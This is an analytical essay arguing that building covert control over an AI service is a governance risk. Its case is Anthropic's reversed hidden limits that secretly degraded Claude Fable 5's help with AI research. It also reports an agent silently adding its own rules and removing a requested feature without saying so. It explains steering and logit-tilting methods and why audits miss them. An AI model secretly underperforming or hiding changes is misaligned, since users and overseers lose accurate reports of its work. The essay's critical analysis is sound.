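# Why building a covert control capability is itself a governance risk

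## What a covert control capability is, and the argument against building one

A covert control capability is a standing ability to change how a system treats chosen people without their being able to tell. One example is a wiretapping function built into a telephone exchange. When an operator enters a number, the exchange starts copying that line's calls to a third party, and the people talking hear nothing unusual. Another is a tool that lets an AI company give weaker answers to certain accounts while the screen looks the same as ever. The builders usually have a particular use in mind, often a defensible one. The governance question is whether building the capability creates a risk apart from that first use.

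Security specialists have long argued about this, mostly in debates over wiretaps and exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data. In 2010 the Obama administration planned to seek a law requiring communications companies to redesign their products for police eavesdropping. In *Wiretapping the Internet*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010) objected that a network built for eavesdropping attracts misuse "both by the people you expect and the people you don't". *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, applies the same worry to AI models.

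### The terms

A means of control is "standing" if staff have already built it and can switch it on with little further work. If the mere possibility of building one counted, the definition would cover nearly every online service, because any company that runs its own servers could, given time, write code to treat one customer differently. "Chosen people" can mean a named individual or everyone whose requests match some rule. Whether they can tell depends on what an ordinary user could notice, which may be far less than a specialist with server logs could find.

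The capability is the means of control, and an exercise is one occasion on which somebody uses it. A company may hold a capability for years without exercising it. Reuse occurs when the owner, the owner's staff, or someone acting on a government's orders uses the capability for a purpose or against a target other than the one that justified building it. For example, an employee who uses a fraud-detection tool against a former partner has reused it. Capture occurs when an outsider who was never meant to have the capability uses it, as when a foreign intelligence service steals the employee's password and uses the tool.

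A company can keep a control capability secret, or only its use. A capability is undisclosed if the public does not know it exists. Its use is unannounced if nobody tells the person it is used on, whether or not the public knows about the capability. For example, a bank that publicly says it screens payments, but does not tell a customer that it has held their payment, makes unannounced use of a disclosed capability.

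The legal scholar David Pozen (2010) makes a similar distinction for government secrets in *Deep Secrecy*. A secret is shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding something, and deep when they don't know there is anything to ask about. In an example he borrows from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, an employee can try to find out what happened in her boss's closed meeting about her work only if she knows the meeting took place. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree, so a capability that a company mentions once, far into a long technical document, falls somewhere between shallow and deep.

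### Where a hosted AI service can change after training

A hosted AI service runs on its provider's computers. The user sends text and gets text back, and the provider controls everything in between. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. An inference-time intervention changes the model's behaviour while it is answering, without retraining it, so a provider can switch the intervention on for some requests and quickly switch it off.

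The simplest place to intervene is the text that the model receives. Most products put a system prompt, a set of developer instructions that users do not see, ahead of whatever the user types. Developers have fair reasons to hide it, since a public prompt helps attackers and competitors. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,249 such instructions from 88 commercial products. Nearly every product had at least one instruction that protected users, and about 40% had at least one that worked against them. One told the assistant to work personal information subtly into its answers and never to reveal that it had access to it. A system prompt that is the same for everyone does not single anyone out, but it becomes a means of covert control once the provider can add or change lines for particular accounts or requests.

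A classifier is a program that sorts requests into categories and can trigger different treatment for some of them, such as refusing the request or routing it to another model.

Other interventions act inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find patterns in these that go with a trait such as caution or flattery. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the activations to push the behaviour towards or away from such a trait. Engineers can get a similar effect by training a small set of extra weights, which they load only when they want the altered behaviour, leaving the original weights unchanged. The AI company Anthropic named prompt changes, steering vectors and this kind of add-on training as possible methods for the hidden limits on help with AI research that it announced and withdrew in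 June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the passage.

At the last step, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the provider can change those probabilities before the software picks a word. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) shows that the provider can use this to produce any pattern of answers, as long as the original model had some chance of producing each word. Let P be the model's probability for a word and Q the probability the provider wants. The model turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so adding log(Q/P) to each word's score multiplies its probability by Q/P, which changes it from P to Q. An output filter works later, by blocking, cutting or replacing text the model has already written.

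Users notice some of this. A refusal is obvious, and a filter may leave a visible gap. Hidden instructions leak when someone gets a model to repeat them. A change of model can show up as a change in speed. In February 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, complained in *Ask HN* (2026), a forum post, that the service had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on the logs and found GPT-5.2 listed instead of the expected GPT-5.3-Codex.

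Steering vectors and tilted probabilities are harder to spot because they add no words to the prompt that could be extracted. Camargo notes that timing measurements or access to the model's probabilities might still expose them. But even a user who proves that the answers have shifted cannot tell from the text alone which layer shifted them, since a different model with Q built in would produce the same text. The paper is theoretical and offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers answers for political or commercial ends.

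Statistical audits help somewhat. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for providers that answer some requests with a cheaper model, a swap that no single response reveals. The auditor collects 200 responses, measures how surprising each would be if it came from the advertised model, and counts the outliers. When one response in ten came from a substitute, the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, but never caught it in one. Honest providers complicate the audit by making undocumented changes to their own settings. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, which makers of closed models do not release. The test covers only the auditor's own traffic, so it would miss a change aimed at somebody else's account.

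### Four borderline cases

A standing, selective restriction is not covert if the person affected can tell that it has been applied. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, for example, has classifiers for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged request goes to an older and less capable model and the user is told which model answered, an arrangement called visible fallback. Developers who connect their own software get a block and a stated reason by default.

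However, the notice can be a small part of the system. In early 2026, OpenAI was rerouting flagged Codex users before it had notices in place, and a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* promised to add them. By April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described a notice in the product and a field in the response logs that named the model. OpenAI did not have to change how it sorted and rerouted requests to disclose the practice. A provider that can remove a notice as easily as it added one still has most of a covert capability.

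Product experiments are harder to classify. Companies routinely give users different versions of a product to compare results, and they seldom say who got which. One commenter in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* suspected OpenAI of doing this with its coding models but offered no proof. A purely random experiment doesn't meet the definition because it doesn't select users for who they are. But if the experiment software also lets staff assign a version to a named account, that function is a covert control capability, whether or not anyone has misused it.

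A payment company that silently blocks a suspected fraudster meets every part of the definition. It also has a good reason, because a thief who was notified would learn which trick had failed. So a covert control capability is not necessarily wrong. But the silence harms honest customers whom the system flags by mistake, because they don't know there is anything to appeal.

An ordinary remote software update doesn't meet the definition because it is neither selective nor concealed. Everyone gets the same version, and anyone can check its number. The channel that delivers the update may still qualify if the maker can use it to send one phone a special version under the ordinary number. A kill switch stops a system or cuts off access to it, often from a distance. The owner of a tractor stopped this way knows that it has stopped, but the maker may not have disclosed the switch before using it.

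### The argument in premises

1. The capability outlasts its first purpose and makes the next use cheaper.
2. Pressure to reuse it will come.
3. Outsiders may capture it.
4. Secrecy weakens the checks that would stop or correct misuse.

Therefore the decision to build needs justification and oversight of its own, beyond those of the first use.

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) develops the point about cost in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, using an imagined vote on street cameras. Twenty per cent of the public oppose any cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want cameras with both. Suppose that 30% of the people in each of the two pro-camera groups object to the price. A proposal for the full system then gets 42% and fails, while plain cameras get 56% and pass. A few years later the cameras are up and the extras cost little, so the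 objection to the price is gone and the full system wins with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance or treated the cameras as a precedent, but the people who wanted only plain cameras have, by voting for them, helped bring about the result they least wanted.

Schneier makes the same point about eavesdropping functions in commercial products. Once the technical work is done, a second government can demand access more easily. In an AI service, some of that work goes out of date quickly, since engineers generally have to compute a new steering vector for each new model. The classifiers, the routing software and the staff's experience last longer, and Volokh counts experience among the things that make a later step easier. A company can also dismantle what it built, and the first premise then no longer holds for that capability.

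Pressure to use the capability can come from a manager who wants to slow down a rival, or from a state. When that pressure expands its use in small steps, scholars call this function creep. The most direct form of pressure is compelled assistance, a legal order that makes a company use or build technical tools for a government. Forethought warns that once AI companies have the skill to alter answers invisibly, "other entities could lean on them", much as governments have leaned on social media companies to hide or promote certain speech. A company without the capability can reply that it has nothing to use, rather than having to argue about whether to use it.

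Defenders of a first step often say that people who can draw a line today can draw it again tomorrow. Volokh answers that different people may be deciding by then, and they may not choose the same line, even if it is easy to define. But he calls slippage a real risk, not a certain one, and the unqualified "will come" in the list above is a forecast that needs a track record to support it.

Someone else can capture the capability without any change of policy. Whoever builds it has to guard it, and Schneier thinks the industry is bad at this. His main example is a dormant wiretapping function in Vodafone's Greek network, which an unknown party switched on and used against members of the government.

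Secrecy makes reuse and capture harder to catch, though it does not by itself cause either. People do not complain about a treatment they cannot detect, and outsiders can demand rules and figures for a capability's use only if they know it exists. Pozen cites the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson for the view that shallow secrets, whose existence is known, let citizens make such demands.

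Reuse and capture are separate routes to harm, so the argument still holds if one of them turns out to be rare. Someone who weighs only the first use overlooks both. An honest, well-supervised team may be right that its own use does more good than harm, and may still leave the company with a capability it should not own.

This conclusion is weaker than "never build". Schneier goes further and calls it "bad civic hygiene" to build technologies that could someday serve a police state. Volokh explains that such caution can lead people to vote down a beneficial first step because they fear the second. His remedy is a firm barrier against the second step, such as a constitutional right, so that people can support the first. The fraud team's silent block can pass such a test if somebody has asked who else could use it and what would stop them.

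### A worked example with invented figures

This example uses invented probabilities. Suppose a company builds a covert capability for a good purpose, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone reuses it for a bad one. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through ten years without bad reuse is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one bad reuse in the decade. If the yearly risk is 1%, the ten-year risk is about 10%.

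If the first use brings 10 units of benefit and a bad reuse does 50 units of harm, the expected harm at the 5% rate is about 20 units, twice the benefit. At 1% it is about 5 units, half the benefit. Expected harm equals the benefit at roughly 2.2% a year. All four premises are consistent with any of these rates, and only evidence about how often such capabilities have been misused later can narrow the range.

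The chance of bad reuse depends as much on how long the capability exists as on the yearly rate. If the company dismantles it after two years, a 5% rate gives about a 10% chance, the same as ten years at 1%.

The 40% also overstates how much risk the decision to build adds. If the company had built nothing, someone might still have made the tool from scratch for the bad purpose. If the chance of that is 2% a year, it comes to about 18% over the decade, so building early adds about 22 percentage points. The expected harm from building is then about 11 units, nearly equal to the benefit. A constant yearly rate is also a simplification. Pressure may come in bursts, during a war or after an attack, in which case a few quiet years are poor evidence that the rate is low.

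## The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the general public at that time. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies got the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also published a 319-page system card, a technical report describing the model's abilities and risks. In an early section on new safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5's help with frontier AI development and that these limits would "not be visible to the user".

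Anthropic rewrote that section two days later, and the original wording is no longer in the current card. Willison quoted part of it at the time. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly released models, quoted a longer extract in his Interconnects essay *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

### What Anthropic announced

The limits covered requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software that feeds a new model the bulk of its text), systems for spreading training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well than it could. Anthropic introduced its list of techniques (prompt changes, steering vectors and add-on training) with "methods such as", so readers cannot tell from the passage which ones it used.

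The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". The effect was negligible for nearly all customers, but the limits could cover a much larger share of the affected organisations' traffic. If every organisation sent the same amount, that share would be about 30%. Organisations that build AI models probably send far more than the average customer, and if the affected ones sent 1% of all traffic, the share would be about 3%. Even at 3%, a customer whose main business was training models could have run into the hidden limits every day.

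Anthropic used a visible fallback to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for other sensitive subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), estimated that these safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. The post's list of covered subjects, which Interconnects quotes beside the card, left out frontier AI development. A customer who read only the post would have concluded that Anthropic announced every downgrade.

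Anthropic had therefore disclosed the capability, though faintly, while leaving each use of it unannounced.

### Why Anthropic limited the model, and why it hid the limits

Anthropic said the limits were meant to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrict those most willing to break the terms.

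The original passage gave no reason for hiding the limits. Anthropic gave one only when it reversed the policy, in a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It thought it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with "very few false positives", and release the model sooner. Anthropic was already using a visible method for the other subjects, and it chose the hidden one partly because it was quicker.

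Lambert objected mainly to the concealment. He wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict its product, called the visible filters intellectually consistent, and asked why Anthropic had not used one for AI research. He also wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. Anthropic estimated that few customers would encounter the limits, but researchers could not check whether they were affected.

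Other critics cared more about who gained. According to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried. He argued that the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

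Telling users when the limit applies answers most of Lambert's complaint, part of Ball's, and none of Howard's. A limit on rivals' work benefits Anthropic commercially whether or not it makes anyone safer, so Anthropic's motive would have been open to doubt even if the limit had been disclosed. Secrecy made that doubt harder to resolve, because outsiders could not examine the limited requests to judge whether they were dangerous or merely competitive.

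The hidden limits also conflicted with Anthropic's own published standards. Under Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic trains for, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so. The constitution rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means secretly performing below its ability. Forethought concluded that training a model to behave a certain way does not guarantee that customers will get that behaviour. Even if the model had learned to meet this standard perfectly, the software around it would still have violated it.

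The hidden limits also complicated Anthropic's safety assessment. In the same card, the company considered whether a fault in training might lead its model to undermine research at other AI developers. It judged consistent attempts unlikely and counted the new limits as a mitigating factor, since they gave rivals less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. According to the changelog, the first version of the card had a footnote to this passage about the alignment of models running with the hidden limits, which Anthropic removed after the reversal. A rival's engineer who received subtly poor code during those first days could not have known whether the cause was a faulty model or a deliberate policy.

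### The reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. On 10 June Anthropic told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the limits visible by giving flagged requests the same fallback as requests on the other subjects. It published the revised system card on 11 June but needed a few more days to give developers a reason for each refusal in one of its settings.

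An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives under the visible system while the company refined its classifiers. In November, Anthropic still acknowledged in its developer documentation that harmless machine-learning work could trigger the refusal category for frontier AI development, according to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), an article on a German technology site. Honest researchers therefore probably face more interruptions than they did under the hidden system, but they now know when one happens and can rephrase the request, complain, or take the work to another company.

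Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals. Lambert credited Anthropic with moving quickly but said the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

Outsiders noticed the covert control because Anthropic had described it in a passage of the card. Anthropic, which had customers and a reputation to lose, abandoned the control about a day after they noticed it. That can be read as hopeful, but without the passage, critics would have had only a vague impression that Fable 5 was weaker at some tasks than at others, which is true of every model.

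### The accusations of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and this time built part of the restriction into the model's training. The company explained in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that it had held back the research skills that could most directly accelerate AI development. Breunig quotes the passage in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026). These skills include improving the architecture of language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on AI chips. In these areas Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5.

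Anthropic also wrote that the training changes had not affected related abilities, such as coding and traditional machine-learning research, and that it did not alter "these capabilities" while serving the model to users. A small set of topics, including kernels for certain unusual chips, would trigger a visible fallback to Claude Opus 5. Read strictly, the sentence about serving covers only the listed abilities in the new models and is not a general promise never to intervene secretly.

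A limit set in training is not a covert control capability in the sense used here, because every customer gets the same weights, Anthropic announced the change, and nobody can switch the limit on for one account. But it can leave a user just as puzzled, because a poor answer about kernels looks the same whether the model lacks the skill or is being held back.

Two weeks after the release, users began accusing Claude of sabotaging their work. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) traces the dispute to a 24 November post by Pietro Schirano, who, according to his LinkedIn profile, had once been a contract engineer for Anthropic. Schirano wrote that Claude models would try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage", and that he had built a tool to send such work to rival models. Jake Kozloski, the founder of a dating service, complained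 that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' stated skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. KIberblick reports that another developer, who posts as Astropulse, offered a comparison of two of his training runs as evidence against Claude. Claude had managed one run for 24,000 steps, and Google's Gemini Neon had managed the other for only 4,000.

Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, denied the charge. He told Schirano that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while serving the model, and repeated that it had limited some research skills in training. In a longer post a few days later, he wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He acknowledged June's hidden limits, called them a mistake, and said that Anthropic had withdrawn them on 10 June. He added that some of the circulating screenshots came from the outdated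 Fable 5 card.

Arbus suggested that at least some of the reports described "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. He wrote that this also happens outside machine learning and in Opus 5.5, which did not have the new training limits. Kozloski's account is compatible with this explanation. If it is accurate, the Claude agent agreed to add a feature, removed it under a rule of its own, and did not report the removal. That is a serious failure, but it could have happened without anyone at Anthropic singling out his company.

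Nobody has established that Anthropic sabotaged these projects. Breunig found only screenshots and second-hand stories, with no complete session records or repeatable experiments. Astropulse compared two runs under different agents, which may have made different choices at every step. He also had Gemini, a competitor's model, audit his other projects for signs of interference. Some users treated Claude's apologies as confessions, but Breunig points out that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even when it made a good choice.

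Breunig's own experience supports a more ordinary explanation, which is that developers train current models to get on with a task without constantly asking questions. When he ran some unusual experiments, Claude would take a passing remark as an instruction and silently change many settings before the next run. Written rules about changing one thing at a time largely fixed this. He saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's GPT, in GLM, another rival model, and even in models with their guardrails removed, which a hidden policy at Anthropic would not explain.

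Better tests would look for the different effects expected from each explanation. A training limit should affect every customer, mainly in the areas Anthropic named. Overcaution should appear in long tasks on any subject, and the session's record should contain the rule the model made for itself. A hidden limit like the one in June depends on a classifier, so results should improve when a user rewords the same request enough to avoid triggering it. Breunig mentions AI development benchmarks on which Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, but these can't distinguish between the explanations because the announced training limit should also produce that result.

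For now the ordinary explanations are more likely. Anthropic has publicly denied the specific charge, and the same symptoms appear in other companies' models. But outsiders cannot fully check the denial. Arbus asked affected users to send in their session numbers, so the accused company would be investigating itself. Statistical audits like the ones TokenRhythm proposed need the model's weights, which Anthropic does not publish. Breunig traces much of the suspicion to the decision in June. That policy lasted about two days, but five months later it was still making what is probably an innocent fault look like sabotage.

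### Did Anthropic build anything new?

The June method could serve purposes other than slowing down rivals. Forethought gives the example of a model trained to be impartial that favours a particular government whenever a classifier detects certain questions. A provider could apply such a change to one political party or one person, and Forethought thinks this would be far easier to hide than a change in what the company trains the model to do. It infers that others could pressure a company that has this capability to use it.

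A good objection to this inference is that anyone who hosts a model can already alter it. Anthropic owned the weights, ran the servers and wrote the system prompts long before June 2026. By its own account, it had also been running classifiers on its models for some time. Its researchers knew how to steer a model from the inside, and the Fable 5 card describes them doing so in safety tests to suppress signs that the model knew it was being tested or graded. A government that wanted slanted answers could have asked for them a month earlier. On this view, Anthropic combined parts it already had, and the only real change was that the public found out.

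The objection is right that the possibility was not new, but wrong if it treats a collection of parts as a working system. Anthropic's own record shows the gap. In the card's discussion of model welfare (whether a model might have something like well-being), Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused "repeated reasoning failures" in deployed copies of Mythos 5. The company saw this as apparent distress and began to track it. The released version did not raise the measured signs of distress above the unmodified model's.

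Anthropic tells this story out of concern for the model, but it is also evidence of the engineering that a hidden limit requires. The first attempts impaired the model's reasoning in a way that the company's staff could see. A limit that visibly impairs the model will not stay hidden for long, so a covert version needed at least some trial and correction. Because Anthropic's staff did that work, the next person who wants a hidden limit would not have to start from nothing. The card does not give the number of engineers or weeks involved, so the amount of work saved could be large or trivial.

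Some parts of the hidden system have lasted better than others. Anthropic still needs classifiers that recognise frontier AI development, because the visible fallback depends on them. It has probably retuned them, since it expected the visible system to flag more harmless requests, but the reversal changed only what happens after a request is flagged. Any steering vectors made for Fable 5 are probably out of date, but the staff still know which prototypes failed. In its June statement, Anthropic promised visible safeguards but did not say what would happen to the code for the hidden ones.

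An example with invented figures shows how much this ageing matters. Suppose the yearly chance that somebody makes Anthropic use a hidden control for a bad purpose is 2% if the company has to build it from scratch and 3% if it already has one. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such use is about 18% without the head start and about 26% with it. If the head start is worthless after the first year, because the model has changed and the staff have moved on, the difference shrinks from eight percentage points to less than one. People who disagree about how worrying June was may simply disagree about how long the head start lasts.

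How much a finished tool matters also depends on who is applying the pressure. It makes little difference to a government that has legal powers and can wait a year for a company to build what it wants. It helps a government much more if it wants results within days, during a crisis. It also helps an employee acting alone, who might manage to point an existing control at a new target but would struggle to build, test and install one without colleagues noticing.

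The backlash, however, discourages further hidden interventions. Before June, one would have broken a general standard in Claude's constitution. After Arbus's denial and the Fable 5.2 announcement, secretly degrading answers about AI research would also contradict specific public statements. Employees would have a clearer reason to refuse or to report it, and Anthropic has seen how its customers react. For the company, this may well outweigh the temptation to save some engineering time. But it protects users only if somebody finds out and speaks up, and a new use might not concern AI research.

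## Function creep: how systems come to serve new purposes

Anthropic aimed its hidden limits at AI research, and critics could reasonably worry that somebody would later use the same method for something else. Scholars of surveillance have long studied this kind of function creep. Most of their cases are police databases, wiretapping laws and health apps that the public knew about, so they offer little evidence about secrecy. But they are relevant to the first two premises of the argument against building such a capability, which are that having it makes the next use easier and that pressure for a next use will come.

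### What the term covers

The Dutch legal scholar Koops, in *The concept of function creep* (2021), defined the term as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. Hundreds of publications a year already used the term, but Koops found no earlier paper about the concept itself.

"Proper activity" means what a system is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. The explainer *Function creep* gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull although its function is to hit nails. A change is transformative when the system starts doing a different kind of thing. A DNA database for murder and rape cases is not transformed if it doubles in size because there are more murders and rapes, but it is if the police begin to use it mainly to catch burglars.

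"Imperceptibly" describes the overall transformation, though each step towards it may be public. Legislators may even vote on every step, taking it for a small extension of what they already have. Koops writes that such change looks linear but is not. The change is contestable for the same reason that it is imperceptible, which is that nobody presented it as a big change, so it did not get the debate that a big change deserves.

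New uses are not always bad. In *Function creep en privacy* (Prins, de Vries and colleagues, 2011), a theme issue of the Dutch journal Justitiële verkenningen, Prins called function creep an inherent feature of innovation. Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation by asking whether people have acknowledged how much is changing. Suppose a city council openly debates whether the police may search its traffic cameras, and votes yes. This is a new use, perhaps an unwise one, but not function creep. It would be function creep if the police got the same access through a software upgrade that the council approved as maintenance, even though the cameras would do exactly the same thing.

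Function creep changes the rules for using a system, or the common understanding of them, until a new use becomes part of the job. An officer who looks up a former partner in a police database is misusing it, which colleagues would recognise as breaking a rule, but the database's accepted purpose stays the same. Misuse can become function creep if supervisors tolerate it for long enough.

A slippery-slope argument, by contrast, is a forecast. Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you may like, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Function creep does not by itself confirm this causal claim, because the new use might have come about another way even without decision A.

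### Inventive users, or technology with its own momentum?

*It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009) offers an explanation for the growth of forensic DNA databases, mainly Norway's. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) summarises that explanation in three parts: users are creative, people can interpret a surveillance technology in more than one way, and the "moral terrain" shifts once the technology is in place. People who would once have opposed any DNA database may not object to adding one more type of crime to a database they have lived with for years. This explanation differs from a common view that surveillance tools spread under their own momentum until something stops them.

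Bøge and Lauritsen describe a Danish example of function creep. Denmark's police started a DNA database in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes, such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary had not come up in six years of political debate, and the law did not let the police register burglars. That autumn, the police on the island of Bornholm faced what they considered an epidemic of burglaries. They noticed that the law did let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. The old laboratory method had needed visible blood or semen, but a new one could also extract a profile from saliva on the cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles that burglars often left behind.

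The Bornholm police collected cigarette butts and bottles and had the DNA profiles stored as unidentified. When they charged somebody with burglary, they took a blood sample and compared it with the database without adding it. In early 2001 one burglar matched four stored profiles, and the police eventually charged him with 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method. In Copenhagen the police used it to connect drug sellers with the stands they abandoned during raids. By 2004 the unidentified profiles from burglaries greatly outnumbered all other profiles combined. Parliament did not agree to let the police register burglars and most other people charged with imprisonable offences until 2005.

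The database made this easy, but a local force with a problem still had to spot the gap in the law and work out a procedure. Legislators then accepted what had become normal practice. Bøge and Lauritsen conclude that surveillance spreads only when people work to align laws, technology and other people.

Sometimes that work goes badly. In 2005 seven European countries agreed to let each other's police search their DNA databases, and in 2008 the European Union adopted much of the plan, with a deadline of August 2011. But some member states had no database, and some governments struggled to win majorities for the necessary laws. The countries had also defined their DNA profiles differently, which raised the risk of false matches, and much of their home-grown software was incompatible. Although the expansion had powerful backers and a legal mandate, Denmark was still not fully connected when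 Bøge and Lauritsen wrote in 2017, years after the deadline.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz objects to the word "creep" because it suggests that systems normally keep to their original purpose. Developers build face recognition and similar systems to be reusable, so Kornweitz treats repurposing as normal. Kornweitz also criticises Koops and others for treating changes of function as exceptions that regular reviews could catch.

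Kornweitz adds that the mere possibility of a new use can endanger people. The UN's World Food Programme, which held biometric data on people who received food aid, announced a partnership to improve its logistics with Palantir, an American data company with ties to intelligence agencies. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would punish them for supplying data to the Americans, although the programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data.

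But Kornweitz goes too far in calling function creep the normal mode of "any algorithmic system". Being easy to reuse doesn't mean a system will be reused, or that the new use will be harmful. One of Kornweitz's own examples is beneficial. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that scored patients' health risks without considering race. By working out the patients' race separately, they showed that the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. If function creep includes uses like this, the term is too broad to serve as a warning.

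### New purposes, new technology and weaker safeguards

The Danish police gave an old system a new purpose. Markus Naarttijärvi argues in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that two other changes deserve as much attention. Technology can alter what an existing power allows, which he calls a change in "affordances", and legislators can remove the limits on a power while keeping its purpose.

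Phone records are his example of altered affordances. In the 1960s the police could record which numbers somebody called from a landline. Today such records can include a mobile phone's minute-by-minute location. Yet Swedish legislators kept repeating, almost word for word, an old assessment that these records were much less sensitive than the content of calls. The same permission came to allow far more intrusive surveillance without anyone having to request broader powers.

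Sweden also extended its powers to new people, but slowly. In the early 1970s it allowed preventive phone tapping, with a court order, of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom it wanted to deport but could not safely send home. This usually affected at most three people a year. After the murder of the prime minister, Olof Palme, in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered further exceptions and decided they were "out of the question". Another inquiry reached a similar conclusion the next year. The limit stayed in place until 2007, when a new law gave the Security Service wider powers of preventive surveillance. The government defended the law by citing the 1970s rules as precedent.

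The safeguards on Sweden's signals intelligence eroded faster. In 2008 the country's defence radio agency gained the power to tap cables carrying communications across the border. After a public outcry, the government promised a clear boundary between military intelligence and law enforcement. At first, the police and the Security Service could receive relevant reports but could not direct the collection. In 2013 they gained the right to direct it, on condition that they received nothing about matters already under criminal investigation. In 2019 legislators dropped that condition as impractical, though they still barred the two agencies from using the material in criminal investigations.

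Naarttijärvi thinks rollbacks like these attract less public interest because they are technical. They are a particular danger for covert controls, which their owners tend to justify as narrow. Anthropic, for example, defended its invisible safeguard partly by saying that it could aim the safeguard precisely. A later manager could aim it more broadly without changing its purpose.

### How a first step changes the price of the next

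The Swedish government needed the old rules as a precedent. Volokh's cost-lowering slope works without one, as in his example of the street cameras, where face recognition fails if somebody proposes it at the start but passes once the plain cameras are up. A fuller version of the example shows which voters make the difference:

| Share of voters | What they want | Plain cameras? | Then face recognition? |
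|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | Full surveillance, whatever it costs | Yes | Yes |
| 26% | As little surveillance as possible | No | No |
| 14% | Plain cameras and nothing more | Yes | No |
| 18% | No spending on cameras, but full use of any the city has bought | No | Yes |

Plain cameras get 56% of the vote, and face recognition then gets 60%. The 18% who oppose the purchase but do not want to waste it decide the second vote. They also make the decision hard to reverse. A proposal to take everything down gets only 40%, because the city has already spent the money these voters wanted to save.

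Volokh assumes that a proposal needs about 55% support to change the law. If the swing group were 12% instead of 18%, with the other six points going to opponents of surveillance, face recognition would get 54% and fail. Volokh also gives a version with no such group, in which 30% want no cameras, 40% want plain cameras and 30% want face recognition. The 40% vote with the supporters of face recognition to install cameras, then with the opponents of cameras to block face recognition. So the first step is dangerous only if cost was the main objection for enough of the later decision-makers.

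This description seems plausible for many managers. A manager might never pay engineers to build a hidden control for a minor purpose, yet agree to use one that already exists. Inside a company, that manager may also be the only person who has to agree. But the builder can deliberately make new uses expensive to add. Volokh, for example, suggests buying cameras that are incompatible with face recognition.

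### TraceTogether: a promise that the law did not support

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones running the app exchanged Bluetooth signals and stored a record of the encounters for 25 days. An infected user could upload this record for contact tracers. The government later handed out small tokens that did the same. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the country's Smart Nation programme, said the data was "purely for contact tracing".

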